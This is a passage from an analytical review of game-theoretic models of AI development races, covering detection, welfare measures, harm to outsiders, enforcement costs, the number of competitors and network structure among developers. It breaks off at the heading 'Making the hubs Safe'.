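| Detection probability | All-Safe is better for the group above p_r = | Conditionally Safe prevails above p_r = | Always Safe prevails above p_r = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

A strategy "prevails" if it risk-dominates Always Unsafe. As detection improves, Always Safe overtakes Conditionally Safe. This is because an Always Safe player takes the whole market whenever its Unsafe rival is caught, while a Conditionally Safe player has switched to Unsafe play and can be caught too. Above a detection probability of about 0.49, Always Safe prevails at any level of setback risk.

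Han and colleagues find that less monitoring can then raise social welfare. With a setback probability of 0.2 and a detection probability of 0.5, both Safe strategies prevail and developers earn 1 per round. Without monitoring, neither Safe strategy would hold, and an all-Unsafe population would earn 1.6. Very strong monitoring also removes the conflict between private and common interest, but it does so by making Unsafe play so unprofitable that all-Safe becomes the better outcome for the group. Han and colleagues note that welfare is lower in this case.

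Where the setback risk is high, they find that welfare peaks at an intermediate level of monitoring. Judging by the payoffs, this may be because some detection helps the group by making Unsafe play rarer, but developers still experiment with it occasionally, and strong detection lowers payoffs further when they do. At a setback probability of 0.7, an all-Unsafe population earns 0.6 per round with no detection, 0.45 with a detection probability of 0.5, and nothing if detection is certain.

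Under a harsher rule, a developer that gets caught loses its income for many later rounds as well. This changes nothing in a short race, but in a long one it has the same effect as certain detection if the penalty covers a substantial part of the race. A regulator that can keep a product off the market for a long time may therefore not need to inspect often. Detection costs nothing in the baseline model, but it does have a cost in later models with paid private regulators.

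### Who bears the setback risk

The published matrix leaves out the setback risk when Conditionally Safe meets Always Unsafe. This omission hardly matters in a short race, but in a long race with no detection it determines whether the reversed dilemma occurs.

If a Conditionally Safe developer bears the risk of its own Unsafe rounds, its payoff against Always Unsafe falls from 2 to 1.4. This raises the condition's threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, the value at which all-Safe becomes better for the group, so the reversed dilemma disappears. Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe now do equally well against an Unsafe rival, so the choice between them depends on whether two Safe developers earn more than two Unsafe ones, which also determines which outcome is better for the group.

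In a calculation with the published payoffs, 100 developers, β = 0.1 and a setback probability of 0.3, the population is all Unsafe about 35 per cent of the time in the long run. The figure rises to about 89 per cent when the payoffs are corrected so that Conditionally Safe developers bear their own risk. Unsafe play then prevails where it is best for the developers, so a regulator has no excess caution to correct.

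Even on the published payoffs, "Safe play prevails" overstates the result. Each of the two strategies earns more than the other when it is rare, and they earn the same when 60 per cent of developers are Conditionally Safe. This mixture can last a very long time if selection is strong. While it lasts, only encounters between two Conditionally Safe developers would be Safe, about 36 per cent of the total.

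In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a developer that finishes second faces no risk. That rule is a less convincing defence of the omission in a long race. For most technologies, it is hard to believe that a company could neglect safety for hundreds of thousands of rounds and face no risk because a rival finished half a step ahead.

Han and colleagues' test of shared setbacks, which left the short-race thresholds unchanged, supports the same conclusion. In a long race, the dilemma zone shrinks as the rival's losses grow, and eventually disappears. They see this as an advantage of shared risk, because more developers take risks that benefit the group. With no detection and fully shared losses, their condition for Conditionally Safe is identical to the corrected one above, because both multiply the same payoff by 1 − p_r. This part of the long-race result is not robust to collective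 setbacks, although the journal abstract describes the results as robust to them.

### When a rival's exposure pays

The reversed dilemma remains at intermediate levels of detection even after the entry for Conditionally Safe is corrected, because Always Safe carries no setback risk and so needs no such correction. At a detection probability of 0.3, Always Safe prevails when the setback probability is above about 0.34, but all-Safe is better for the group only above about 0.45. At a setback probability of 0.4, for example, an all-Unsafe population would earn 1.09 per round, compared with 1 for an all-Safe population. Yet even if Conditionally Safe developers bear their own risk, the population is all-Unsafe only about 24 per cent of the time, again with 100 developers and β = 0.1.

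Here the reversal comes from the rule that a caught developer's business goes to its rival. A Safe developer earns 0.6 in a round when its Unsafe rival escapes detection and 3 when the rival is caught. At a detection probability of 0.3, it earns 1.32 on average, more than the 1 it would earn against another Safe developer. Because Safe developers profit from having Unsafe rivals, Safe play spreads even where the group as a whole would earn more without it.

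If we recalculate on the assumption that nobody inherits the lost business, all-Safe is better for the group above a setback probability of 0.29, but Always Safe prevails only above 0.48. Between these two values there is an ordinary dilemma, with too little safety. Combined with the correction for Conditionally Safe, this assumption removes the reversed dilemma at every level of detection.

When a regulator withdraws a company's product, customers may well switch to a careful supplier, but they may also abandon the technology or have no close substitute. The reversal is therefore possible when the chance of detection is intermediate, but it depends on what customers do after a company is exposed.

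Even with both corrections, monitoring reduces developers' earnings if the setback risk is low and safety is expensive. At a setback probability of 0.2, they earn 1.6 per round if nobody monitors them and 1 if they all play Safe, whatever one assumes about customers.

The comparison of short and long races also holds the setback probability fixed while the race becomes ten thousand times longer. Han and colleagues say in the first version of the paper that they assume a disaster can occur only once the race is complete, though they acknowledge that smaller disasters might come earlier. If each Unsafe round instead carried its own risk of about 0.5 per cent, the total risk would be 30 per cent over the 67 rounds of the short race and more than 99 per cent over a thousand rounds. Almost any long race would then lie in the compliance zone.

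### Which races to regulate first

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts drew policy advice from these results in a March 2021 article for The Conversation. They divided the hundreds of AI races, which have different objectives, into "AI sprints" and "AI marathons". They argued that it makes sense to regulate sprints because developers who ignore safety always win them. Marathons need regulation less urgently, and regulating them can hold back useful work. The races due to end soonest are therefore the most important to regulate, and a single rule would not suit them all.

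The article simplifies the model by recommending regulation of sprints without mentioning the short races in which the risk is so low that Unsafe play is better for the developers. It also attributes the difference between sprints and marathons partly to careless developers not always winning marathons. In the equations, they still finish first against a Safe rival, but the prize is too small to make others copy them.

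*A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, a summary by Han and colleagues, could be misread as giving the opposite advice. It says that risk-taking in the long-term case "should be regulated for society's benefit", which sounds like a call to restrain it. Their journal abstract is clearer, and calls for "the promotion of risk-taking".

Whether a regulator should restrain or encourage risk can depend on the length of the race alone. With a setback probability of 0.4 and no detection, Unsafe play prevails in the short race. Developers then earn 46.2 per round, compared with 51 if all were Safe, so a regulator should restrain them. In the long race, with the same risk, speed and costs, the published payoffs favour Safe play, which earns 1 per round when Unsafe play would earn 1.2, so the advice is to encourage risk.

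### How could a regulator know?

Han and colleagues argue that a regulator doesn't need to know exactly when a race will end, only whether it will end early or late. The number of years is a poor guide, because the classification depends on the size of the prize relative to the income earned during the race. A ten-year race still counts as "short" if the prize is far larger than the market income earned over those ten years.

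The published payoffs allow an estimate of where the policy reverses. With no detection, a reversed dilemma appears when the prize falls below a threshold of just over a quarter of the total market benefit over W rounds. For a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 per round, this happens at about 9,100 rounds. If Conditionally Safe developers bear their own setback risk, the reversal never happens, however long the race.

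A regulator could observe current sales, but would have to judge the future prize mainly from forecasts. Developers have reason to skew those forecasts, describing the prize as close and enormous to attract investors or as remote to avoid regulation. Forecasts of an imminent prize can also speed up the race, as Han and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper.

The summary also describes a version of the race with no fixed length. After each round, another is needed with probability ω, so the race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. That is 100 rounds if ω is 0.99 and a million if ω is 0.999999. An observer would have little chance of telling these two races apart during the first few dozen rounds.

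*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which places developers on networks instead of letting any developer meet any other, recommends regulating a race of unknown kind as if it were short. The example above gives some support to this default. Developers lose 4.8 per round if the short race is wrongly left alone, and 0.2 per round if safety is wrongly enforced in the long one. But the loss in the long race accumulates over many more rounds, so the comparison favours regulation only if one measures welfare per round.

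Han and colleagues point out that even a regulator who knew the race's length would still have to estimate the risk and the gain from Unsafe play, for which early data are scarce. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds few attempts to quantify the near-term or long-term effects of proposed AI regulations.

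## What counts as social welfare here, and how much depends on it?

The conclusion that regulation can do harm depends on how one measures welfare. Han and colleagues measure it as the developers' average payoff per round. They write early in the paper that AI should benefit developers and "interested users in society", but they give users and bystanders no payoff and only compare what developers earn if all are Safe with what they earn if all are Unsafe.

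Other texts describe the same quantity in broader terms. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* refers to "societal interest", and the article in The Conversation warns that over-regulation could work against society's interests and prevent benefits such as better cancer diagnosis and climate modelling. The equations include these benefits only to the extent that patients' or governments' payments show up as developers' income.

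Income is a reasonable stand-in for wider benefit if customers pay roughly what a product is worth to them and nobody else is affected. It is a poor one if the prize includes business taken from companies outside the race, or if an accident hurts people who never bought the product.

### Welfare in each zone

The paper's supporting information maps the average payoff over different speeds and risks. In the short race, payoffs are lower in the compliance zone than in the innovation zone. Payoffs within the compliance zone are the same at every speed, because nobody there uses the extra speed. Payoffs are lowest in the dilemma zone. In the long race, payoffs are much smaller throughout.

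The next table gives examples calculated from the published payoffs, with s = 1.5 and no detection.

| Race and zone | Setback probability | What prevails | Payoff per round if all play Safe | Payoff per round if all play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, innovation | 0.1 | Unsafe | 51 | 69.3 |
| Short, dilemma | 0.6 | Unsafe | 51 | 30.8 |
| Short, compliance | 0.9 | Safe | 51 | 7.7 |
| Long, innovation | 0.1 | Unsafe | 1 | 1.8 |
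| Long, reversed dilemma | 0.3 | Safe | 1 | 1.4 |
| Long, compliance | 0.6 | Safe | 1 | 0.8 |

Within the short race's dilemma zone, the payoff falls from about 51 at the lower edge to about 17 at the upper edge. Just above the upper edge, Safe play prevails and the payoff returns to 51. A slightly more dangerous technology can therefore triple developers' payoff, because the danger is then large enough to make them play Safe.

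The figures for the long race are low partly because they are averages over a million rounds. In total, two Safe developers earn 5,100 each in the short race and about 1,005,000 each in the long one. The long race therefore pays each of them nearly two hundred times as much overall, even though the average payoff per round is fifty times higher in the short race.

### Total payoff instead of payoff per round

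The same choice of measure determines whether the short race has an innovation zone. Two Unsafe developers win the same prize as two Safe ones, but if s is 1.5 they win it in two thirds of the time. Dividing by the number of rounds therefore makes their payoff 50 per cent higher.

Suppose we count the total payoff from the race instead. If the prize is large enough for the round payoffs not to matter, the totals, in units of the prize B, are:

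| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | 1 − p_r | (1 − p_r)/2 |

All-Safe now gives the higher payoff whenever 1/2 exceeds (1 − p_r)/2, which is true at any positive risk. The innovation zone vanishes. If developers also compare totals when they decide whom to copy, Safe play prevails when 1/2 exceeds three halves of (1 − p_r), or

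p_r > 2/3.

These are the two published thresholds with s set to 1. Speed still determines who wins, but it no longer adds to what the winner gets. The dilemma zone runs from zero to two thirds, regardless of the size of the speed advantage.

The round payoffs hardly change this. With the prize at 10,000 and W = 100, two Safe developers earn 5,100 each in total, and two Unsafe ones earn 5,133 each if neither has a setback. All-Safe therefore gives a higher expected total when the setback probability is above about 0.7 per cent. At a setback probability of 20 per cent, forcing everyone to play Safe lowers the payoff per round by 17 per cent, as in the earlier example, but raises each developer's expected total by 24 per cent, from 4,107 to 5,100.

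Welfare and copying need not be based on the same measure, either. Managers may well copy rivals based on their income per year even if a government cares about the total. Safe play then prevails only above the original 0.78, and the dilemma zone covers everything below it.

A good reply to this objection is that time has value, because a developer that finishes early can enter the next race. Over 200 rounds, two Safe developers complete two races, while two Unsafe ones complete three. At a setback probability of 0.2, an Unsafe developer can expect 3 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 12,000 in prizes, compared with 10,000 for a Safe one. If another race of the same kind always follows, the average payoff per round is the right measure of a developer's long-run earnings.

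However, this holds only if a company recovers from every setback in time for the next race. If the first setback puts it out of business, an Unsafe developer gets through four races on average before the one that ruins it, and collects 20,000 in prizes. A Safe developer earns the same sum in 400 rounds and is still in business to earn more.

It also requires a steady supply of prizes, which is plausible for successive generations of a commercial product but much less plausible for lasting supremacy. Han and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the model treats a distant goal such as artificial general intelligence (a system with broad human-like abilities) as the end of a single race, although reaching it may take the combined results of several.

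A prize that can be won only once is still worth more if it comes sooner, but usually by less than the model assumes. If a race lasts three years when both developers play Safe and two when both play Unsafe, and each year of delay takes 5 per cent off the value of the prize, then saving the year justifies a setback probability of up to 5 per cent. Averaging the prize per round raises that limit to 33 per cent. The higher limit could be right for a technology that becomes obsolete quickly, or for a medical system that would save many lives in the extra year. Without a reason of that kind, the innovation zone for a one-off prize is much smaller than in the published charts.

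The time saved may also be smaller than s implies. Han and colleagues note that the race could take longer if Unsafe behaviour is discovered repeatedly or the public loses trust, but they leave both effects to future work.

### Harm to people outside the race

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* defends the baseline model's focus on individual risk. It argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users, whereas countries with nuclear weapons are less exposed to unintended disasters from their own arsenals. But the baseline model leaves out immediate users, and harm that reaches developers first may still spread. The review itself lists the neglect of users and the wider social context as a gap in existing models, though some later models include users as players.

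It is easy to add outside harm to the short race. Write x for B/2W, which is a Safe developer's share of the prize per round, and H for the harm that one setback does to outsiders, also expressed per round. Leaving out the small round payoffs, an all-Safe population produces x per developer. An all-Unsafe population produces (1 − p_r)sx for each developer but does expected harm of p_r H, so all-Safe is better when

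x > (1 − p_r)sx − p_r H,

which rearranges to

p_r > (s − 1)x / (sx + H).

When H is zero, this is the published threshold, 1 − 1/s. The table shows how the threshold changes as H grows, for s = 1.5. The second column gives H as the total harm of one setback.

| Harm per round, H | Total harm to outsiders | All-Safe is better above p_r = | Safe play prevails above p_r = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.33 | 0.78 |
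| x | a third of the prize | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 3x | equal to the prize | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 5x | five thirds of the prize | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 30x | ten times the prize | 0.02 | 0.78 |

The last column doesn't change because developers copy whoever earns most, and outsiders' losses don't affect developers' earnings. Each increase in H therefore widens the dilemma zone and shrinks the innovation zone. When outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, the threshold falls to a third of its original value, whatever the speed advantage.

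At a setback probability of 0.2, a rule that makes everyone Safe lowers developers' payoff on the published measure by 10.6 per round, from 61.6 to 51, so it looks like over-regulation. If H is 5x, or 250, Unsafe play also causes an expected harm to outsiders of 50 per round. Subtracting that harm leaves welfare of 11.6 under Unsafe play, compared with 51 if everyone plays Safe, so the rule raises welfare more than fourfold.

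A regulator that can estimate the risk but not the harm can calculate how large the harm must be to justify suppressing Unsafe play. If the probability of a setback is 10 per cent, suppression is worthwhile when the harm to outsiders from a setback would exceed about 1.2 times the prize. At 1 per cent, the harm would have to exceed about 16 times the prize. The innovation zone therefore remains for products whose failures are rare or affect only the company, but it nearly disappears for a system whose failure could do damage on a national scale.

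Leaving out the public also leaves out the benefits to users. If users gain in proportion to what developers gain, both sides of the original comparison grow by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 1 − 1/s. Once outside harm is included, these benefits partly offset it. Suppose users gain two units for every unit that developers earn. With H still at 5x, the threshold rises from 0.08 to 0.16. That is still well below 0.33, but an account that added only the harm would exaggerate the case for regulation.

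In the long race, with b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, all-Safe is better when the setback probability is above 1/(2 + H). Raising H from 0 to 2, where outsiders lose as much as the developer, lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Conditionally Safe starts to prevail at the same probability on the published payoffs, so the reversed dilemma disappears. If H is greater still, the long race has an ordinary dilemma, with too little safety. The advice to encourage risk in long races therefore depends on the assumption, among others, that a setback harms the public less than it harms the company responsible.

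Making developers pay for the harm would bring their private interests closer to the common interest. If each Unsafe developer had to pay H in full after a setback, the threshold at which Safe play prevails in the short race would fall from 0.78 to 0.54 for H = x, and to 0.24 for H = 5x. But a developer that suffers a setback loses everything it gained from the race, so it may have nothing left to pay with. Liability would work only if the developer had other assets or insurance.

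### When the rival shares the loss

The test of shared setbacks by Han and colleagues, which left the short-race thresholds in place, covers one kind of wider damage. A Safe developer loses a fraction γ of its payoff, from none (0) to all (1), when its Unsafe rival has a setback. Its average payoff against an Unsafe rival then becomes

(1 − γp_r)π_SU.

In the long race, Unsafe play spreads further as γ rises. Conditionally Safe now risk-dominates Always Unsafe only when

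p_r > (1 − π_SS/π_UU) / (2 − γ).

With the usual values and no detection, this threshold is 0.25 at γ = 0, 0.33 at γ = 0.5 and 0.5 at γ = 1. The threshold for Always Safe rises from 0.64 to 0.74. The extra damage makes developers less careful because it falls on those who took precautions. An Unsafe developer that has a setback loses everything regardless of γ, while its Safe rivals earn less as γ rises, so fewer developers imitate them.

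γ affects what developers copy. It doesn't affect which outcome is better, because it changes payoffs only when a Safe developer meets an Unsafe one. Harm to the public, H, does affect which outcome is better, but not what developers copy.

Other race models treat disaster differently. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a paper on a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely, describes one in which the danger is a global calamity and "no one wins". The baseline model can come closer to this if two Unsafe developers also suffer from each other's setbacks. Suppose that each keeps its winnings only if neither has a setback, and that setbacks are independent. In the short race, all-Safe is then better when

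p_r > 1 − 1/√s.

For s = 1.5, that is 0.18 instead of 0.33. The threshold at which Safe play prevails also falls, but only from 0.78 to 0.71. Sharing the loss consistently therefore shrinks the innovation zone even if no one outside the race is harmed.

### What enforcement costs

The baseline measure also leaves out the cost of regulation, which makes regulation look better than it is. In the dilemma zone at a setback probability of 0.6, making everyone Safe raises welfare by 20.2 per developer per round, so enforcement could take up to two fifths of a Safe developer's income before it did more harm than good. The gain is smaller near the edge of the zone. If enforcement took 10 per cent of a Safe developer's income, regulation would raise welfare only above a setback probability of about 0.40, compared with 0.34 if enforcement were free.

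Han has since argued for including such costs. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) define social welfare as the population's total payoff minus what an outside institution spends on incentives. They applied this definition to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with 50 players rather than to the AI race. They let the institution reward cooperators or punish defectors, and varied both the size of the incentive and how much the institution had to spend to produce it.

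Reward and punishment of the same size and efficiency led to the same level of cooperation, but reward gave positive welfare over a much wider range of conditions. Punishment gave positive welfare only if each unit the institution spent took more than two units from a defector. Even when the ratio was three to one, welfare was highest at an intermediate penalty, with cooperation at about 80 per cent, so raising the penalty further until everyone cooperated would have lowered welfare.

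Reward does better than punishment partly because of how welfare is counted. A reward is a cost to the institution and income to the player, so the two cancel out if each unit spent delivers one unit of reward. A punishment costs the institution money and also reduces the player's payoff. If each unit spent delivers more than one unit of reward, the institution raises measured welfare by spending, whether or not anyone changes behaviour. This explains why the paper finds that efficient rewards should be as large as possible, which would be hard to apply to a real budget.

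Later work continues with this measure. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) identifies cases in which the spending that maximises welfare differs from the spending that achieves cooperation most cheaply. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that two stable outcomes with similar levels of cooperation can differ substantially in welfare once one subtracts the cost of maintaining them. Subtracting the institution's costs makes the measure more complete, but the only benefits it counts are the players' payoffs. A study of the AI race that used it would still need a separate term for harm to the public.

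In the baseline race model, the market benefit for a round disappears if two Unsafe developers are both caught. This makes sense if nobody uses the withdrawn products. If the regulator imposes a fine instead, the government receives the money, so the developers' loss is only a transfer.

Counting fines in this way strengthens the finding that players in long races can be too cautious. At a detection probability of 0.5, the published payoffs make the group better off if everyone plays Safe when the probability of a setback is above 0.33. If fines stay in the total, that threshold rises to at least 0.5. Safe play still prevails at every level of risk, including the now wider range where Unsafe play would produce more.

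On the other hand, detection in the model does not directly prevent accidents. A developer that is caught loses a round's income but continues at the same speed and with the same chance of a setback. Inspection can reduce accidents only by making Unsafe play less profitable and so less common. The baseline model omits the harm an inspector would prevent by finding a dangerous fault and stopping the release, even if no developer changed its strategy.

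## Do more competitors, or unequal ones, make the problem worse?

The results so far come from races between two developers with the same abilities. Han and colleagues also analysed the race for any number of developers, N. They keep the prize and the market benefit fixed, so a larger group divides the same rewards. A Conditionally Safe developer continues to play Safe only if everyone in the group did so in the previous round.

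### One Unsafe developer is enough

In a short race, we can again count only the prize, in units of B/W. If all N developers play Safe, each gets 1/N. If any play Unsafe, the Safe developers get nothing and the Unsafe ones share a prize worth (1 − p_r)s.

When everyone is Unsafe, each developer gets (1 − p_r)s/N. All-Safe is better for the group when 1/N exceeds this amount. N cancels out, so the threshold is p_r > 1 − 1/s, the same as with two developers.

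To find out which behaviour prevails, add up what each strategy earns over every possible make-up of the group. Safe earns 1/N when everyone is Safe and nothing otherwise. Unsafe earns (1 − p_r)s when it has no Unsafe rival, half of that when it has one, a third when it has two, and so on. If H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, Safe play prevails when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

The table gives the thresholds for s = 1.5. The third column, calculated from the same payoffs, shows the risk above which a developer in an all-Safe group loses by switching to Unsafe.

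| Developers | All-Safe is better above p_r = | Switching alone to Unsafe doesn't pay above p_r = | Safe play prevails above p_r = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Suppose the setback probability is 0.8 and B/W is 100. With two developers, each gets 50 per round if both are Safe, and one that switches to Unsafe gets 30, so neither has a reason to switch. With five developers, each gets 20 if all are Safe, but one that switches still gets 30, because a lone Unsafe developer takes the whole prize no matter how many rivals it has.

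A larger group is also more likely to include an Unsafe developer. If 90 per cent of a large population is Safe, a Safe developer has a 90 per cent chance of meeting no Unsafe rival in a race of two. That chance falls to 66 per cent in a race of five and 39 per cent in a race of ten. Han and colleagues say this is why the dilemma zone grows with N while the compliance zone almost disappears.

An agreement that relies only on mutual assurance is also less likely to hold with more developers. When there are five, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a setback probability of 0.87, or across 88 per cent of the dilemma zone, compared with three quarters when there are two. In that range, each developer would gain by breaking the agreement even if it were sure that all the others would keep it.

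The threshold above which all-Safe is better stays fixed as developers are added only because the model leaves out harm to the public. Each additional Unsafe developer can cause a setback of its own, while the prize stays the same size. If the harm to outsiders from one setback equals the value of the prize, all-Safe is better when the probability of a setback is above 0.11 with two developers, 0.06 with five and 0.03 with ten.

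### More developers in a long race

In a long race, adding developers weakens the case for safety, because each one pays the full safety cost out of a smaller share of the market. With no detection, all-Safe is better for the developers only when p_r exceeds Nc/b. With b = 6 and c = 1, the values Han and colleagues use in their long races with larger groups, this threshold is 0.33 for two developers, 0.5 for three and 0.83 for five. With six or more, safety costs use up the entire market, so all-Safe isn't better at any level of risk.

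With the published payoffs, Conditionally Safe prevails above c/b (0.17) for any group size, so with five developers the reversed dilemma runs from 0.17 to 0.83. But as in the two-developer race, these payoffs leave out the setback risk that Conditionally Safe developers would face from their own Unsafe rounds. If that risk is included, Conditionally Safe prevails only above Nc/b, and the reversed dilemma disappears.

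The result also depends on the market being fixed. If new entrants bring in new customers, b rises with N and safety stays affordable. Developers could also share some of the cost of safety. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions consortia that maintain common safety benchmarks, and joint red-teaming, in which companies attack systems together to find their faults.

### Teams that know where they stand

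In *Racing to the Precipice* (a 2013 report, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already reached a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. They looked for the race's equilibrium instead of modelling how behaviour spreads.

In their model, n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

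Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

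safety level = µ/(en),

or at 1 if this comes to more than 1. More teams and greater enmity both lower safety, while a wider spread of capability raises it, because cutting corners then changes the result less often.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The next table gives the probability of disaster calculated from their formulas, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

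| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Reducing enmity can help a great deal. With five teams, lowering enmity to e = 0.5 reduces the three probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.45. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

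The finding that more teams are worse has one exception. Extra teams lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the probability of disaster is about 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still see little use in splitting teams up, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew about one another.

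In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous when the two leading teams are close. A leader that knows its lead sets its safety level at the lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A team that knows it is far ahead need not take such a risk, so when enmity is low and the spread of capability is narrow, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

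### When a small lead is not decisive

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, as in the baseline race, any lead is enough to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two states. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)).

The curve has the same shape as the copying rule in the evolutionary models, but here m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and over 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

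Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. As decisiveness, m, approaches zero, both states choose full safety. This supports the earlier suspicion that the winner-takes-all rule accounts for much of the baseline result.

It also qualifies the warning about information. States that know each other's capabilities may compete less if the gap between them is wide, or cut corners if it is narrow. In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below m = 6 and more dangerous above it. The race is still safest when neither state knows even its own capability, but a state with a working research programme is very unlikely to know so little.

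The danger grows further if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version. When both states contribute equally to overall safety, each receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions. With no information and enmity at 0.9, the formula gives a safety level up to 45 per cent lower than when only the winner's precautions count.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War cases to illustrate the effects of information. The United States expanded its missile force in the late 1950s when it believed it was far behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The public launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close rival and sped up the American satellite programme. They give only one case for each combination of public or private knowledge and a large or small gap, so the cases show how the mechanism could work but don't test it.

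In both these equilibrium models and the evolutionary ones, competition can lead developers to take more risk than is good for them, and extra competitors usually make this worse. The models differ on whether a group can be too safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, finishing sooner has no value in itself and full safety does not reduce the group's payoff, so there is no innovation zone. The baseline race also has no innovation zone if one counts the total prize instead of the payoff per round.

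The baseline race gives all developers the same ability, but the equilibrium models can also represent a leader and a laggard. A large gap between them can make a race safer if the laggard gives up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and others, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

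A leader might also offer the laggard something in return for not racing. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, but if technological leadership is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

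### Developers with more connections than others

Inequality can also mean that some developers have many more rivals than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira, Lenaerts and Han, *Scientific Reports*, 2022) models this by placing developers on a network. Each link is a separate race between two developers, and developers can copy only those they are linked to.

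The baseline model has a well-mixed population, in which every developer is linked to every other. On a square lattice, each developer has four neighbours. In a scale-free network, most developers have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. Cimpeanu and colleagues used two types of scale-free network, one of which contains many triangles, meaning that a developer's rivals are often rivals of each other.

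Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated 100 developers in the well-mixed population, 1,024 on the lattice and 1,000 on the scale-free networks, where developers had four links on average. Each developer started as Always Safe or Always Unsafe at random. A developer's success was its total payoff from all its races, and selection strength was 1, ten times the usual baseline value. On scale-free networks the simulations ran for 10,000 generations, each with as many chances to copy as there were developers. The results were averaged over the final 1,000 steps, and over 25 runs on each of ten networks.

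The lattice made almost no difference, even when each developer had eight neighbours. On the scale-free networks, Unsafe play became less common in almost all parameter regions of the short race, especially when the networks contained many triangles. The paper charts the reduction but gives no overall percentage. The reduction was greatest in the upper part of the dilemma zone, at setback probabilities of 0.65 and 0.78 for s = 1.5. Near the bottom of the zone, the network didn't help, so Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that hubs reduce the need for regulation in a short race but don't remove it.

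Hubs seem to matter because their many links give them large total payoffs. In short races with a setback probability of 0.5, a Safe hub with 40 rivals, half of them Safe, earns 20 × 50 = 1,000 per round, counting only the prize. On the same basis, an Unsafe rival with only two links earns at most 150, so it is likely to copy the hub, even though Unsafe play earns a higher payoff in any single race. As more rivals become Safe, the hub's payoff rises towards 2,000.

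An Unsafe hub in the same position starts with a higher income, 2,250, but as rivals copy it, it has fewer Safe developers to beat and its income falls towards 1,500. A Safe hub with Safe followers therefore ends up richer than an Unsafe hub with Unsafe followers, provided that the group does better when every developer is Safe.

The effect depends on hubs having high total payoffs as well as many links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the well-mixed population. They interpret this division as accounting for the resources needed to maintain links. Payoff per link would also be the right measure if developers judged a rival by its return on each project rather than by its total income.

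Long races are less favourable to safety because hubs tend to play Unsafe, whether or not that is better for the group. This reduces the need to encourage risk where developers are too cautious, but Unsafe play also persists at some levels of risk where the group would be better off if everyone played Safe.

### Making the hubs Safe

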